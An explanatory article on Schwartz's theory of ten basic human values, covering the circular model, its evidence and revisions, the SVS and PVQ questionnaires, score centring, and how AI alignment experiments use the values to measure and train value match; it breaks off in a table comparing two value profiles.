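# Schwartz's ten basic human values as materials for alignment experiments

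## What are Schwartz's ten basic values?

The theory of basic human values is a social psychology theory about what people consider important in life. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has developed it since the late 1980s. Schwartz proposes that people in all cultures recognise the same ten broad values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. People differ in their value profile, which is the relative importance they give to each of the ten.

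AI alignment researchers have used the ten values to write and score experiments. Alignment usually means getting AI systems to do what people intend or to respect what people value, as *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most didn't define "values" and used preferences as a stand-in, often a choice between two options. Such a choice shows which answer a person likes better, but not what they cared about when choosing it. Schwartz's theory gives experimenters an explicit definition of values and a fixed list of them.

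### What counts as a value

In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) defines values as desirable goals that hold across many situations, differ in importance and act as "guiding principles" for a person or a group. He uses the word neutrally, though in ordinary speech it often means good values. Wealth and authority therefore count as values alongside honesty and social justice.

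Schwartz's papers up to 1992 listed five features of values. His 2012 overview lists six, and Schwartz (2022) restates them. Most of the examples below come from *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (Schwartz, 2023), a chapter written for the European Social Survey.

1. Values are beliefs that carry feeling. People who prize independence become agitated when someone threatens it and despair when they cannot protect it.
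2. Values refer to desirable goals, such as social equality or fairness, and these goals motivate action.
3. Values apply across situations. Honesty can matter at work, in sport, in politics and among friends.
4. Values serve as standards for judging actions, policies, people and events. The judging is rarely conscious. People tend to notice their values when a decision sets two that they cherish against each other.
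5. People order their values by importance, and the order characterises them as individuals.
6. Trade-offs among several values guide action. Going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence, at some cost to hedonism, self-direction and stimulation.

Schwartz added the point about trade-offs later, and it matters a good deal for experiments because if one act can serve four values at once, an observer who sees only the act cannot tell which of them motivated the person. Schwartz also narrowed the definition. The earlier version allowed a value to be either an end state or a way of behaving, but he later found no conceptual or empirical support for treating ways of behaving as a separate kind.

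By these criteria, security and independence are values. Thirst is not, because it is a bodily need, and neither is a fondness for blue ties, because it is too specific.

An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something specific, and it usually reflects several values. In 2002–3 the European Social Survey asked more than 35,000 people whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. *Basic Human Values* reports that respondents who prioritised conformity and tradition tended to disagree, while those who prioritised hedonism and universalism tended to agree. Inferring values from attitudes is risky. A person who names freedom of speech as the most important goal for the country is probably tolerant and intellectually open, but Schwartz points out that a member of an intolerant fringe group who fears the government might give the same answer. Attitudes also change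 with circumstances. In one widely used four-question survey, replacing "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs" substantially changed how many respondents counted as materialists.

A norm is a group's shared expectation about conduct in a particular setting, such as queueing at a bus stop. Members can follow the same norm for different reasons. One person may queue out of conformity and another out of concern for the people in front. A personality trait is a habitual pattern of behaviour or feeling, whereas a value is something a person thinks worth pursuing, so a timid person can prize adventure. The word "ambitious" can name a trait, when it describes how hard someone strives, or a value, when it describes what that person considers important.

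### From three requirements to ten values

The six features define what a value is but don't specify which values there are. To identify them, Schwartz starts from three requirements that every individual and society has to cope with: the biological needs of individuals, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival and smooth functioning of groups. People cannot meet these requirements alone, so they turn them into conscious goals with names that they can use to talk about them. On this account, those goals are values.

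Schwartz derives conformity, for example, from the needs of social interaction and group survival. Individuals must restrain impulses that would hurt others if interaction is to go smoothly and groups are to hold together. Words such as "politeness", "obedience" and "self-discipline" express that restraint as a goal. Self-direction comes from an organic need for mastery and from social interaction's need for some autonomy and independence; "freedom", "creativity" and "choosing own goals" express both. Universalism, in Schwartz's account, depends partly on experience. It emerges when people meet others from outside their extended primary group, recognise that groups depend on one another, and become aware that natural resources are scarce.

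The table gives each value's central goal, the requirements Schwartz derives it from, and one everyday example. Six examples adapt dilemmas from *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on AI advisors. Those dilemmas set one value against another, so some situations appear in two rows.

| Value | Defining goal | Requirements | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
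| Self-direction | Independent thought and action: choosing, creating, exploring | Biological, interaction | Leaving a stable job for an art residency |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Biological | Moving to an unfamiliar city for the adventure |
| Hedonism | Pleasure and enjoyment of the senses | Biological | Spending a free afternoon over a long lunch |
| Achievement | Personal success through competence, by society's standards | Interaction, group | Missing a close friend's birthday to prepare a work presentation |
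| Power | Status, prestige, and control over people and resources | Interaction, group | Seeking a promotion for the authority over staff |
| Security | Safety, harmony and stability of society, relationships and self | Biological, interaction, group | Turning down the art residency to keep a steady income |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts and impulses that would upset others or break social expectations | Interaction, group | Letting the boss pay for dinner because the boss insists |
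| Tradition | Respect for, and commitment to, the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Group | Keeping a religious fast as one's grandparents did |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people with whom one has frequent contact | Biological, interaction, group | Going to the friend's birthday and preparing less |
| Universalism | Understanding, tolerance and protection of all people and of nature | Biological, group | Refusing a better-paid job at a company with questionable ethics |

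Schwartz distinguishes several values that are easy to confuse. Power and achievement both concern social esteem, but achievement means performing well in a concrete task, whereas power means holding a dominant position in the wider social system. Conformity and tradition both involve subordinating oneself to outside expectations. Conformity is to the expectations of parents, teachers or bosses, which may change, while tradition involves fixed expectations from long-standing customs and beliefs. Benevolence covers only people one knows, while universalism extends to everyone. Benevolence and conformity can produce the same helpful act, but a benevolent person helps from an inner motive and a conforming person helps to avoid bad consequences for himself or herself. An experimenter who writes a story about a helpful employee therefore has to give the employee's reason for helping, or readers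 may see a different value from the intended one.

Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle and gathers them into four higher-order values: openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence.

### Where the list came from

Schwartz began from a problem in the work of the American social psychologist Milton Rokeach, who had no theory from which to sample values. Rokeach's 1973 Value Survey asked people to rank two sets of 18 values, one of end states such as a world at peace and the other of ways of behaving such as politeness. According to Schwartz, Rokeach collected a very large number of values from the literature, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits, then cut them down to a set that overlapped as little as possible. Rokeach wanted the survey to be reasonably comprehensive and universally applicable, but conceded that nobody could yet claim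 it was. Schwartz judged that it left out critical content, including tradition and power.

Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky started instead from the three requirements. In *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values* (1987), they derived eight domains: enjoyment, security, social power, achievement, self-direction, prosocial, restrictive conformity and maturity. They then analyzed ratings of Rokeach's 36 values from 455 people in Israel and 331 in Germany using smallest space analysis, which plots each value as a point and places values with similar patterns of ratings close together. If the domains were real, the values in each should fall in a separate region, and those of seven domains did so in both countries. *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values* (1990) reported the same seven in samples from Australia, Finland, Hong Kong, Spain and the United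 States. Social power, studied only in Hong Kong, also appeared there. The relations among the domains were similar across the samples, with an exception in Hong Kong.

The list of ten values dates from *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), which drew on evidence from 20 countries. It dropped maturity from the earlier list and added stimulation, tradition and universalism. By 1994 Schwartz had data from 25,863 respondents in 97 samples from 44 countries, collected with a new 56-item survey that replaced Rokeach's 36 items. The geographical range is impressive, but the social range is narrower, since 83 of the 97 samples consisted of schoolteachers or university students. Schwartz limits the test to contemporary literate cultures.

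The three requirements alone do not settle the number of values at ten, since Schwartz and Bilsky had derived eight domains from the same three. Schwartz also describes the divisions between values as convenient decisions about "where one fuzzy set ends and another begins". He considered an eleventh value, spirituality, covering goals such as inner harmony and meaning in life. It met the definition of a value, but he doubted that it followed from the three requirements, and so doubted that people in every culture would recognise it.

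There is better evidence that the list leaves out little. Virtually every item on other researchers' lists, from several cultures, fits under one of the ten values. Schwartz also reports that when researchers in 18 countries added items they thought the survey had missed, those items correlated as expected with the existing values and no further value emerged. This is reasonable support for the list's coverage, though the values can be divided more finely. After hundreds of studies had used the 1992 theory, Schwartz and colleagues (2012) divided the ten into nineteen narrower values. The experiments on AI have mostly used the ten.

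### Two senses of alignment

Describing those experiments requires a few terms from machine learning. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a piece of text will continue; chatbots run on such models. A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model to respond to. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, which changes the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Value materials are the texts, dilemmas, profiles or training examples that an experiment uses to present a value.

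"Alignment" has two meanings in this research. One is value match, the similarity between an AI's value profile and its user's. Park and colleagues studied value match with 121 participants, who filled in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory and then read AI advisors' replies to eight dilemmas, each of which set two values against each other. The researchers compared a participant's scores on the two values and treated the option linked to the higher score as the one the participant's values favoured. One advisor recommended that option and argued from the participant's preferred value. Another recommended the same option but argued from the opposing value, and a third argued from the preferred value for the opposite option. For example, if the choice is between a friend's birthday party and a work presentation, advice to go to the party for the friend's sake matches participants who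 rank benevolence above achievement and mismatches those who rank achievement higher. The researchers could produce a match or a mismatch without retraining a model.

The other meaning is value training, or changing a model's parameters so that it expresses chosen values. This fits the description in *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) of value alignment as aiming to modify a model's preferences with respect to specified target values, although the paper also counts prompting, which leaves the parameters unchanged. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) provides a simple example of value training. The researchers wrote 594 short descriptions of the ten values, such as one for achievement about aiming high and working hard. They had language models rate these descriptions on scales such as one from 1 to 6 for how far a statement motivates the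 model's actions. For each target value, they then replaced the model's ratings with 1, kept its ratings for the other nine values, and fine-tuned the model on the result. When the target was achievement, for example, the aim was a model that gave achievement very little importance and otherwise answered much as before.

That procedure doesn't use any user's profile. It succeeds if the target value moves in the direction the researchers chose, whether or not anyone would want an assistant that gives achievement low priority. Value match is defined only relative to a particular person, so fine-tuning a model toward benevolence will make it match some users better and others worse.

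## Why are the ten values arranged in a circle?

The ten values form a circle because Schwartz places compatible values side by side and conflicting values far apart. For example, a person who stays late at work to win a promotion is pursuing achievement and power together, but the same choice goes against benevolence if a friend needs help that evening. Schwartz assumes that any action in pursuit of one value has psychological, practical and social consequences for the others, and that the pattern of these consequences may be much the same everywhere.

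The conflict between competing values arises within a single act. Schwartz notes that people do pursue competing values, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings. Someone who works late one day can still spend Saturday helping a friend move house.

### Neighbours and opposites

Clockwise from self-direction, the values are universalism, benevolence, conformity and tradition together, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, and back to self-direction. The table gives the motive Schwartz sees in each pair of neighbours. He lists twelve pairs, rather than the ten that a plain ring of ten values would have, because conformity and tradition share one segment and each borders both benevolence and security.

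| Neighbours | Shared motive |
|---|---|
| Self-direction, universalism | Relying on one's own judgement and feeling at ease with diversity |
| Universalism, benevolence | Promoting others' welfare over selfish interests |
| Benevolence, conformity | Behaving in approved ways that keep relationships close |
| Benevolence, tradition | Devotion to one's own group |
| Conformity, tradition | Putting social expectations before oneself |
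| Conformity, security | Protecting order and harmony in relations |
| Tradition, security | Preserving social arrangements that make life certain |
| Security, power | Controlling relationships and resources to hold off uncertainty |
| Power, achievement | Social superiority and esteem |
| Achievement, hedonism | Self-centred satisfaction |
| Hedonism, stimulation | Pleasant arousal |
| Stimulation, self-direction | Interest in novelty and mastery for their own sake |

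Neighbouring values in the circle have similar motives, and the similarity decreases with distance until the motives conflict. Benevolence resembles universalism in its concern for others and conformity in its respect for approved behaviour, but universalism and conformity have much less in common with each other. Tradition conflicts with stimulation because accepting inherited customs makes it harder to seek novelty. Power conflicts with universalism because seeking dominance over people is hard to combine with accepting them as equals. A single act can also express two neighbouring values while going against one across the circle. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of defying authority, which fits both self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity.

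### Four groups on two axes

Schwartz summarises these oppositions with two axes, each of which has a higher-order value at either end.

The first axis has openness to change at one end and conservation at the other. Self-direction and stimulation make up openness to change, which favours independent thought and action and readiness for new experience. Security, conformity and tradition make up conservation, which favours order, self-restriction and resistance to change.

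The second dimension runs from self-enhancement to self-transcendence. Power and achievement are self-enhancement values because they concern one's own success or dominance over others, while universalism and benevolence are self-transcendence values because they concern the welfare of other people.

The axes are at right angles, so a person's place on one doesn't determine their place on the other. An environmental campaigner and a ruthless entrepreneur may both prize independence and dislike routine, yet differ greatly in how much they care about other people's welfare. A questionnaire that covered only the first axis would give them similar scores.

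Hedonism is missing from both lists because it shares elements of openness to change and of self-enhancement. Pleasure is exciting, like stimulation, and focused on oneself, like achievement. Schwartz and colleagues report that hedonism was closer to openness to change than to self-enhancement in about two thirds of samples. A researcher who reduces the ten values to four groups therefore has to assign hedonism to one group, split it or leave it out.

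Conformity and tradition share a wedge of the circle because they have the same broad goal. Schwartz puts conformity in the inner part and tradition in the outer part because distance from the centre represents stronger conflict with the values opposite, and tradition conflicts with openness more than conformity does. He changed the theory to include this arrangement after his first large set of results contradicted an earlier version. Those results therefore can't count as a successful test of the shared wedge, although later ones can.

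### Personal and social focus

A different line through the circle separates values by whose interests they regulate. Power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction have a personal focus, and mainly govern how people express their own interests and characteristics. Benevolence, universalism, tradition, conformity and security have a social focus, and mainly govern how people relate to others and affect others' interests. Universalism and security are next to the dividing line, and Schwartz calls them boundary values because their goals also regulate how people pursue their own interests.

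The personal and social focuses each include values from more than one of the four groups. Stimulation and power both have a personal focus but belong to different higher-order values. The same is true of benevolence and tradition, which both have a social focus. An experimenter who compares a kind AI advisor (benevolence) with an adventurous one (stimulation) therefore changes both the higher-order value and the focus.

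Schwartz later also divided the values by their relation to anxiety. People pursue conformity, tradition, security and power partly to cope with an uncertain world, by avoiding conflict, keeping the current order or controlling threats. He calls these self-protective values. Hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism and benevolence express motives free of anxiety, which he associates with growth. Achievement belongs to both groups, because meeting social standards can calm a person's worries as well as affirm their competence.

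### The sine-wave prediction

Researchers can test the circular order with any outside variable, such as age, voting or trust in an AI advisor. Schwartz argues that if the variable correlates most positively with one value and most negatively with another, its correlations with the remaining values should fall steadily from the first to the second in both directions round the circle. For example, Schwartz reports that people who prize stimulation, or its neighbours hedonism and self-direction, are more willing to adopt innovations such as the internet, while people who prize conformity, tradition and security are less willing.

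With a further assumption about spacing, the rise and fall becomes a sine wave. Suppose that each value is a direction on a flat map and that the outside variable is an arrow on the same map. A value's correlation with the variable then depends on how far the value points along the arrow, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

correlation = A × cos(θ − φ)

Here θ is the value's angle on the circle, φ is the angle at which the correlations peak, and A is the height of the peak. If the ten values are evenly spaced, each is 36 degrees from the next. If a variable's correlations peak at universalism with a value of .40, then benevolence and self-direction, each 36 degrees away, should correlate .40 × .81 = .32 with it. Conformity and stimulation, at 72 degrees, should correlate .40 × .31 = .12. The correlations turn negative beyond 90 degrees, and power, directly opposite universalism,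 should correlate −.40.

The table shows these idealised figures beside real ones. Schwartz reports a study that measured how ready 151 Jewish schoolteachers in Israel were for social contact with Israeli Arabs.

| Value | Angle from universalism | Idealised correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 0° | .40 | .40 |
| Benevolence | 36° | .32 | .13 |
| Conformity | 72° | .12 | −.19 |
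| Tradition | 108° | −.12 | −.41 |
| Security | 144° | −.32 | −.31 |
| Power | 180° | −.40 | .05 |
| Achievement | 216° | −.32 | .12 |
| Hedonism | 252° | −.12 | .10 |
| Stimulation | 288° | .12 | .12 |
| Self-direction | 324° | .32 | .32 |

The observed figures rise and fall once, apart from a small bump at achievement, but the low point is at tradition rather than power. Schwartz had predicted this, reasoning that contact with Arabs exposes people to customs that differ from their own, which threatens those who prize tradition. He expected power and achievement to matter little because the Arab minority had little impact in the areas where Jewish Israelis competed for status and success. With the values still 36 degrees apart, the best-fitting single wave accounts for about 72% of the variation among the ten figures. However, it peaks between self-direction and stimulation, not at the value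 with the highest correlation.

These data almost perfectly match the predicted order, but they only roughly fit the particular curve that a stronger version of the prediction requires. Even spacing is also a simplification. Schwartz and colleagues caution that the distances between values may be unequal, so the value directly across the circle isn't always the one in sharpest conflict.

Researchers used to judge the fit to a sine wave by eye or by arbitrary rules. *Detecting Sinusoidal Patterns from Circumplex Models of Psychological Constructs* (Hanel, Zacharopoulos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a numerical index of this fit and found adequate to very good fit in data from the European Social Survey.

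The prediction also helps check experimental results. If people who prize power dislike a particular AI advisor, people who prize achievement should tend to dislike it too. A strong result for one value and none for its neighbours may be due to chance. It may also reflect something special about the situation, which is why Schwartz considers such deviations especially interesting.

### How ratings become a map

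Most of the evidence for the circle comes from multidimensional scaling methods, including smallest space analysis. Respondents rate 56 items, such as "social justice" or "an exciting life", from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The researcher correlates every pair of items across respondents, which gives 1,540 correlations. A program then plots the items as points on a flat surface, placing more highly correlated items closer together as far as possible. "An exciting life" and "a varied life" end up near each other and far from "detachment".

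The program does not use the ten values when it makes the map. The researcher then tries to divide the finished map into wedges, one for each value. Schwartz counted a region as confirming a value if at least 70% of the items in it were ones he had judged beforehand could express that value. Drawing the lines leaves room for judgement, since the person doing it knows what the theory predicts. As a partial safeguard, at least two judges also searched each map for meaningful regions that the theory had not predicted.

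The first test of the full circle was the 1992 study of 20 countries, *Universals in the content and structure of values*. Schwartz mapped the average of 36 samples, weighting each equally. All ten values appeared in separate regions and, once he had moved tradition outside conformity, in the expected order. Averaging removes cultural differences along with random noise, so he treated the map as a prototype to compare individual samples against.

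Schwartz made that comparison in 1994, when he drew a separate map for each of his 97 samples. The axis between openness to change and conservation appeared in 96 samples, and the axis between self-enhancement and self-transcendence in 94. All ten values had their own regions in only 29% of samples. The most common result, in 39%, was eight separate values and two that shared a region. In 84% of samples, every value either had its own region or shared one with an adjacent value.

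Schwartz measured how closely each sample matched the predicted order by counting moves, the swaps of neighbouring values needed to turn the observed order into the predicted one. If hedonism appears between stimulation and self-direction, for example, one swap corrects the order. Moving one value behind another, such as tradition behind conformity, counts as half a move. Ten samples matched exactly, and the median was 1.7 moves. All but one sample needed significantly fewer moves than a random ordering would. The match was somewhat better in Europe and other Western countries than in the Far East and South America. Schwartz concluded that the circle is a reasonable approximation in the vast majority of samples, but that the precise order of all ten values is not universal.

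Schwartz and Sagiv (1995), in *Identifying culture-specifics in the content and structure of values*, examined the deviations in 88 samples from 40 countries. In the average sample, about 16% of the single items deviated from the value they were meant to express. Schwartz reports that most mixing between neighbouring values in their analysis came from random variation rather than stable cultural differences.

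Schwartz later cited analyses of 210 samples from 67 countries, with 64,271 respondents. Most of the samples were again schoolteachers or students. By 2012, he and his colleagues had maps from 344 samples in 83 countries. In 89 of these samples, people answered a different questionnaire, in which they read short portraits of someone and said how similar that person was to them. A similar circle appears with both questionnaires, so the wording of one of them is unlikely to have produced it.

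All these maps are based on differences between people, and they show that people who rate power highly tend to rate universalism low. Schwartz's explanation is that the two values conflict when a person acts. The maps alone don't establish this, but some other evidence supports it. *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter* (Foad, Maio and Hanel, 2020) summarises studies in which people's values changed and values on opposite sides of the circle moved in opposite directions.

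Their own experiments gave a different picture of how people think about values. In the first, 124 undergraduates rated how important values were to them in the past, present and future. Those who rated self-transcendence and self-enhancement values said that both had grown in importance and would keep growing. None of the four studies found signs that younger participants saw a trade-off, though the last found possible awareness of one among older people. The theory allows people to pursue competing values at different times, so these results don't contradict it. But experimenters shouldn't expect participants to notice a value conflict unless the materials make them choose.

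### Objections to ten separate values

Critics have mostly accepted the two axes and questioned the ten values, mainly using confirmatory factor analysis. In this method, the researcher specifies in advance which questionnaire items measure which value, then tests how well that assignment reproduces the correlations among the items. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that such studies often suggested merging adjacent values. Neighbours correlated so strongly that the analysis could barely tell them apart, and items written for one value also reflected the one next to it. But the evidence is mixed, since a factor analysis of data from 23 countries by Schwartz and Klaus Boehnke supported ten distinct values.

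Schwartz replies that his theory predicts the overlap. He describes the values as a continuum, like the colours on a colour wheel, so an item near the boundary between two values will partly express both. He also chose varied items to cover the full breadth of each value, which lowers the correlations among those items and makes each value harder to isolate statistically.

The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the claim that there are ten distinct values, because merging between neighbouring values no longer counts as evidence against the theory. Samples in which opposing values merged could refute it, but these are rare. In 98% of the 1994 samples, at least eight of the ten values had their own region or shared one with a neighbour.

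Another criticism is that values on opposite sides of the circle may not conflict. The psychologist Valerie Braithwaite asked people to rate 18 goals for society and found two factors, one close to universalism and the other close to security. These should conflict on Schwartz's circle, but they correlated positively in her three samples, at .12, .23 and .38. Schwartz attributes this to how people use rating scales. Some people rate nearly everything high and others rate nearly everything low, which pushes all the correlations upwards. In his own survey, more than 80% of the correlations among the 56 items were typically positive. Once he corrects for each person's average rating, universalism and security correlate negatively. He also notes that Braithwaite's two factors had opposite relationships with every attitude and voting measure she reported, which would be odd if the factors were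 independent. The argument is persuasive, but it makes the opposition a matter of relative priorities, since a person can still rate both universalism and security as very important.

The order of universalism and benevolence is less secure than the rest of the circle. In 58% of 112 samples that answered a 40-item portrait questionnaire, the two at least partly changed places, so that benevolence tended to be next to self-direction, and universalism next to conformity and tradition. Both are still self-transcendence values, so the axes are unaffected. But a hypothesis is risky if it depends on self-direction being closer to universalism than to benevolence.

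Schwartz treats the boundaries between the values as matters of convenience, and he wrote in 1992 that a better division might eventually replace his own. On this view, there are ten values only in the sense that there are seven colours in a rainbow. Some divisions can still be more useful than others, and researchers can compare them by how well they predict what people think and do.

### The revision to 19 values

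Schwartz and colleagues made that comparison in 2012. They looked for parts within each of the ten definitions and kept most of those that had some support in the earlier maps and factor analyses. Six values split:

- Self-direction became independence of thought and independence of action.
- Power became dominance over people and control of resources.
- Security became personal and societal.
- Conformity became obedience to rules and avoidance of upsetting others.
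- Benevolence became caring and dependability.
- Universalism became concern for justice and equality, protection of nature, and tolerance.

The revision kept stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition as single values, but defined achievement and tradition more narrowly. It also added two values at the borders between groups. Face (protecting one's public image) lies between power and security. Humility (accepting one's small place in the larger scheme of things) lies between conservation and self-transcendence.

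Narrower values address the factor-analytic criticism. If every item for a value expresses the same limited goal, the items should correlate more strongly with each other and overlap less with those for neighbouring values. The researchers assembled 57 items, three for each value, some new and others adapted from the earlier questionnaires. They gave them to 6,059 adults and students in 15 samples from 10 countries. On one measure of fit, the comparative fit index, the initial model scored .869 among the 3,261 people who answered on a six-point scale, below the usual standard of .90.

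The team then dropped nine weak items and moved another to a different value. The index rose to .915, and no two of the 19 values correlated above .80. In a second group, who had answered on an eleven-point scale, the index reached only .892. Because the researchers chose the changes after looking at these same responses, the improvement somewhat overstates how well the model fits. The maps also supported the model, with at least 17 of the 19 values having their own regions in 80% of the samples. The team could also rebuild the ten original values from the 19, though the index scores of .886 and .860 were a little under the standard.

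In one departure from the predicted order, universalism and benevolence changed places in all 15 samples, with only a partial exception in three. Other researchers had attributed the reversal to items containing the word "should", which gave universalism a sense of obligation. That can't explain it here, because only one of the nine universalism items used the word. Schwartz and colleagues tentatively suggest that protecting nature has become a social norm and a response to a perceived threat, which draws universalism towards the conservation values. They ask readers to suggest other explanations.

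The finer division also predicted opinions slightly better. The relevant values from the original ten explained 14.3% of the variation in people's answers about whether it is hard to get ahead in life without lots of money, and the relevant narrower values explained 16.5%. The figures were 13.0% and 15.3% for opinions on equal rights for homosexual couples.

The larger gain from measuring narrower values is in explanation. In the question about money, the wish to control resources helped explain the answers, and the wish to dominate people added nothing. In the Italian data, a single score for universalism had hidden opposite trends with age. The broad value correlated only .09 with age in an earlier sample. When the team measured its three parts separately in a similar sample, protecting nature correlated .26 with age and concern for justice and equality .17, but tolerance correlated −.13.

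### Choosing between 4, 10 and 19

Because the boundaries between values are conventions, Schwartz and colleagues leave the number of values to the researcher. A study can use all nineteen, the original ten, the four higher-order values, or even just the two halves of the circle, growth and self-protection. Using more values makes an experiment larger. If every dilemma sets one value against another, four values give 6 possible pairs, ten give 45 and nineteen give 171.

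Grouping the ten values into four suits studies of where an effect lies on the two axes, and studies with too few participants to examine each value separately. This level also has the best cross-national support. A study at this level should still draw its examples from several values within each group. If every self-enhancement message is about getting rich, the experiment tests only part of power and doesn't test achievement at all.

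Using all ten values is better than using the broader groups when differences within a group might matter. For example, achievement and power are both self-enhancement values, but people could respond differently to an AI that encourages them to excel than to one that encourages them to take charge of others. However, neighbouring values on the circle are hard to tell apart. Readers may mistake a message about conformity for one about tradition or security, and language models make similar mistakes when they label texts by value.

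Using nineteen values helps when the parts of a broad value could have different effects. For example, an AI system that gives advice on climate policy may appeal to people who want to protect nature but not to people who prize tolerance, and a single universalism score would average the two. Few experiments need this much detail for every value, so researchers can divide only the values their question concerns and keep the rest broad.

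## How is a value profile measured and compared?

Researchers measure a person's value profile with a questionnaire that produces a score for each of the ten values. They then adjust the scores for the person's rating habits and compare them with those of another person or an AI. How they do this can change whether two profiles appear to match.

### The questionnaires

The oldest of Schwartz's questionnaires, the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), lists abstract terms with short explanations, such as "wealth" followed by "material possessions, money". Respondents read the list, choose the values most and least important to them, and then rate the rest relative to those. The scale runs from −1 to 7 and is mostly positive because people consider most values at least somewhat desirable.

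The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures values less directly. Respondents read a short description of a person of their own gender and tick one of six boxes, from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". One portrait for hedonism describes a man who likes to spoil himself and to have a good time. Schwartz asks respondents to compare the portrait with themselves rather than the reverse, because thinking about themselves first would bring many unrelated characteristics to mind, and they might overlook a similarity in values. He also simplified the language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

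The PVQ has versions with 21, 40 and 57 items. The 57-item version, the PVQ-RR, measures the nineteen narrower values as well as the original ten. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares the questionnaires on the points below.

| Questionnaire | Items | Items per value | Form of each item | Minutes | Average alpha, ten values | Samples in which all ten values separate |
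|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVS | 57 (originally 56) | 3 to 8 | Term with explanation | 10–20 | .61 | 30% |
| PVQ-21 | 21 | 2, but 3 for universalism | Two sentences | 2–5 | .57 | 79% |
| PVQ-40 | 40 | 3 or more | Two sentences | 4–8 | .64 | 44% |
| PVQ-RR | 57 | 3 for each of the 19 narrower values | One sentence | 4–8 | .77 | 80% |

Alpha is a common estimate of reliability. It rises when the items for a value correlate more strongly with each other, and when there are more of them. Researchers often look for at least .70, and the PVQ-21 falls well short, with alphas as low as .41 for some values. Its 79% in the last column makes it look better than it is, because all its samples came from the European Social Survey and had more than 1,000 respondents, mostly in richer countries, where the values separate more easily. Most samples for the other questionnaires had 150 to 300 respondents.

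The short form has low reliability partly because Schwartz deliberately chose varied items for it too. One power item is about being in charge and the other is about being rich. Someone who strongly wants to lead but cares little for money might answer 6 and 2, and would get the same power score as someone who answers 4 to both. Schwartz admits that he doesn't know how reliable a two-item score should be. He defends the short form mainly on the grounds that its scores relate to age, politics and behaviour as the theory predicts.

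The choice of items can also hide real differences. A team led by Andres Gvirtz of King's College London analysed answers from more than 80,000 people aged 18 to 75, according to a Russian news report, Газета.Ru's *Психологи научились угадывать возраст человека по его ценностям с точностью 80%* (2026). Within conformity, respect for others rose with age while the wish to behave properly fell, and the two trends cancelled out in the broad score. The PVQ-21's conformity items cover following rules and behaving properly but not respect for others, so the questionnaire could miss the part of the value that rises.

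In experiments on AI, the main danger of an unreliable score is putting participants in the wrong group. If researchers match advice to participants by comparing two scores based on only two items each, they will misclassify some people, which will usually make the effect of a match look smaller than it is. The PVQ-40 and PVQ-RR reduce this risk and take only a few minutes longer. Studies that must use the short form can combine neighbouring values into the four higher-order values, which have enough items for more reliable scores.

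There is good evidence that the SVS and the PVQ measure the same values. When Israeli students completed both, scores for the same value correlated between .44 (conformity) and .70 (stimulation). Each value correlated more strongly with its counterpart on the other questionnaire than with any other value there. Asking an AI to estimate a person's profile from their conversations is a less proven shortcut. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), a study of 20 chatbot users, found that the AI's estimates overstated self-direction and understated tradition.

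### Centring

People use rating scales differently. Suppose Maya rates benevolence 6, achievement 5 and power 4, while Tom rates the same three values 4, 3 and 2. Maya's ratings are all higher, so she appears to care more about power than Tom does, even though both put power last.

Some people rate all values higher than other people do. Centring removes this difference by subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings. If Maya rates benevolence 6, achievement 5 and power 4, and Tom rates them 4, 3 and 2, her average is 5 and his is 3. After centring, both score +1 for benevolence, 0 for achievement and −1 for power, so they have the same priorities.

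Schwartz centres scores because people act on trade-offs between values. Whether Maya works late or helps a friend depends on how she ranks achievement against benevolence, not on her average rating. However, centring treats the whole difference between Maya's and Tom's average ratings as a difference in how they use the scale. If Maya really cares more about everything, her centred scores won't show it.

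When researchers correlate values with an outside variable, such as trust in an AI, Schwartz prefers to keep the original ratings and control for each person's average rating. He advises against also dividing by the spread of a person's ratings, because that would magnify errors and erase real differences in how sharply people distinguish among their values.

Centred scores always add up to zero, so a change in one value's score shifts the centred scores of all the others. If a person's score for one of the ten values rises by 1 point and the other nine stay the same, that value's centred score rises by 0.9 and each of the others falls by 0.1. A researcher who trains a language model to express more achievement could therefore see small declines in the other nine centred scores even if the training didn't affect those values. The researcher can check for this by comparing the centred scores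 with the original ratings.

### Scoring a match

Several methods turn two profiles into a single match score. Suppose an AI has the average profile of teachers in 56 countries and its user has the average profile of teachers in Singapore. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) reports both profiles. It used the SVS and adjusted every sample to the same average rating, so the figures are already centred.

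| Value | User (Singapore) | AI (56 countries) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 4.71 | 4.25 | +0.46 |
| Benevolence | 4.67 | 4.68 | −0.01 |
| Conformity | 4.56 | 4.17 | +0.39 |
| Universalism | 4.25 | 4.41 | −0.16 |
| Self-direction | 3.97 | 4.45 | −0.48 |
| Achievement | 3.60 | 3.85 | −0.25 |
| Tradition | 3.58 | 3.02 | +0.56 |
| Hedonism | 2.91 | 3.41 | −0.50 |
| Stimulation | 2.78 | 2.92 | −0.14 |
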